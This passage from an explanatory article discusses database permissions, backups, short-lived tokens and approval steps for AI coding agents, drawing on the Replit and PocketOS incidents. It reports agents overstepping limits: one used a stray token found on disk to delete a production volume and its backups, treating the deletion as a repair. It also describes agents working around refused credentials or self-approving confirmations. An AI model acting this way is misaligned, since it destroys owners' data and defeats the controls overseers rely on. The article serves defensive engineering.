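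### Why do agents keep such broad rights?

Broad permissions are often the easiest to set up. Abdelwahab admits that Railway's "path of least resistance" produced a token with more access than the work required. The extra access caused no trouble while people used the token for domains, so nobody had a reason to look at it again.

Shared service accounts are attractive for the same reason. If the website, the nightly reports and the agent share one account, there is only one password to manage, but the account needs enough rights for the most demanding of the three. Ugochukwu adds that nobody can then tell from the logs which agent did what. The shop would also find it hard to withdraw a right later, because it could not be sure which programs still used it.

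Many small teams also develop on live data, a practice Supabase acknowledges but advises against. For a solo developer, a second database is extra work with no visible benefit until something goes wrong. Lemkin's case was worse because Replit's design had him developing on live data without his knowledge.

Precise permissions take effort to write. Ugochukwu recommends defining each right as a combination of agent, action and resource, with conditions. For example, a billing agent could issue refunds up to a certain amount for customers in certain regions, instead of having a general right to change billing records. Someone has to set these conditions for every action and revise them when the work changes. Jones considers SQL Server a simple system to configure, but writes that developers and administrators regularly get its security wrong.

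Finally, strict permissions make an agent fail more often. When the database engine rejects a query that would have answered the question correctly, the user thinks the assistant is broken. Granting access to one more table fixes the problem only until the agent needs another, so it is tempting to grant access to all of them.

The PocketOS case adds another difficulty, because it began when a credential did not work. A refusal ends the attempt if an agent's only tool is a restricted database connection, but an agent that can also search files and send requests over the internet may try to get around it. Summers and colleagues tested explanatory error messages, which might also make an agent less likely to look for another way in, but they did not measure this.

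### Which measures would have helped?

The two main incidents call for different remedies:

| Measure | Replit, 2025 | PocketOS, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt rules | in place, but failed | in place, but failed |
| Separate environment for development | missing | in place, but the token also worked outside it |
| Role that can only read production data | would have prevented the loss, given two databases | no effect, because the deletion bypassed the engine |
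| Token limited to one kind of operation | no effect, because the agent already had database access | would have prevented the loss |
| Backup or rollback | restored the data | restored the data, from another site |

Replit has since made separation the default. Its manual page *Development and production databases* explains that the agent can create and modify tables in the development database but can't change the production database. The agent can read live data through a read replica, a read-only copy that the system keeps up to date. Heavy queries therefore run on the copy instead of the database that serves customers.

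A read replica contains the same secrets and hostile reviews as the original. It prevents damage to the live data but not a leak or a false answer, so it still needs privileges and row policies. A development copy avoids leaking secrets only if it holds invented or anonymised records. If the shop copies real customer records into a test system with weaker protection, it creates the second of Jones's openings.

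Replit's separation of development and production databases also has limits that a developer could overlook. Some older applications may still use one database for both. An application may also connect to another company's database, with rights that depend on how that connection is set up. When a developer publishes an application, Replit copies row policies to the production database but not grants, and its support for roles is limited. The shop might therefore restrict `shop_agent` in development and then have to write the grants again for production.

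Replit warns developers not to paste the production database's connection details into a chat, because those details include the password. Pasting them could add the password to K₀, and the agent would no longer be limited to the replica.

### Backups and delayed deletion

A backup protects against an agent only if the agent cannot reach any credential that can delete the backup. The copies at another site met this condition, but PocketOS's ordinary backups did not, since the request that deleted the volume also removed them from view. The shop could keep its backups in a separate account whose password appears nowhere in its code or on its developers' computers.

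A company also needs to know how old its newest backup is and to practise restoring it. SaaStr advises companies to verify their recovery procedures independently, because an agent may be wrong about what can be recovered.

Delayed deletion is a simpler safeguard. Railway's web dashboard already gave users 48 hours to undo the deletion of a volume, but the older API that the agent used deleted volumes immediately. Abdelwahab reports that the API and the backups now have the same delay. Replit keeps a removed production database for seven days.

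The length of the delay matters. The PocketOS deletion happened on a Friday, so a 48-hour delay would have ended on Sunday, before many offices open. The delay also covers only the removal of a whole volume or database. If an agent changes every price in a table, the owner still needs a backup from before the change, and a backup can't undo a data leak.

### Credentials for a single task

Ugochukwu recommends giving each agent its own identity, along with tokens that are valid for one task and expire within minutes. To cancel an order, the agent would ask a separate program for permission and get a token for that action alone. It would request a second token for the refund only after the cancellation. In Ugochukwu's example, the program approves refunds below a set limit, such as $50, and refers larger ones to a person.

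A token that expires in minutes is useless to an agent that finds it in a file three months later. But the short life gives little protection while the token is valid, since PocketOS lost its database in nine seconds. Only a narrow scope limits what an agent can do in that time. The shop would also need to limit the total refunded, or a misled agent could issue ten refunds of $49.

Railway now offers agents a server with short-lived tokens and a fixed set of tools, and the user chooses which projects it may reach. Abdelwahab writes that this makes it impossible for an agent to "go rogue", but that claim can hold only for what the agent does through the server. An agent that can also read files and send its own requests could still use an old token it finds on disk, as the PocketOS agent did. The company also has to delete or replace the old tokens.

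Supabase's connector starts from broader rights, and its settings for read-only access and a single project are optional.

### Can a person approve every query?

Users tire of approving each tool call, as bilharmer warned, and may be tempted by an option to always approve. If an agent makes 300 queries a day and each takes ten seconds to read, the user spends 50 minutes a day reading them. Almost all the queries will be harmless, so the user gets used to approving them.

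Ugochukwu would therefore reserve approval for actions that are irreversible or sensitive, such as deleting production data or transferring money. Read-only queries could run without approval, within the limits of the role. Ordinary program code has to sort actions into these groups, because a model that has misunderstood its task may also misjudge the risk. The PocketOS agent, for example, treated deleting a volume as a repair.

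Replit asks for approval when a developer publishes changes, not for each query. It flags changes that could remove data, and the developer can first test the application on a copy of the production database with the changes applied. The reviewer can therefore see the consequences of a single decision instead of approving hundreds of queries without seeing their effects. But the reviewer still has to understand the question. If the agent has renamed the column `amount` to `total` and the shop's manager doesn't confirm the rename, Replit drops the old column with all its data.

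The agent must also be unable to give the approval itself. Crane asks for confirmations that an agent can't complete, and suggests typing the volume's name or answering a text or email. But an agent that can send a deletion request can also type a name. A message to a phone is safer, as long as the agent has no tool that reads the phone's messages.
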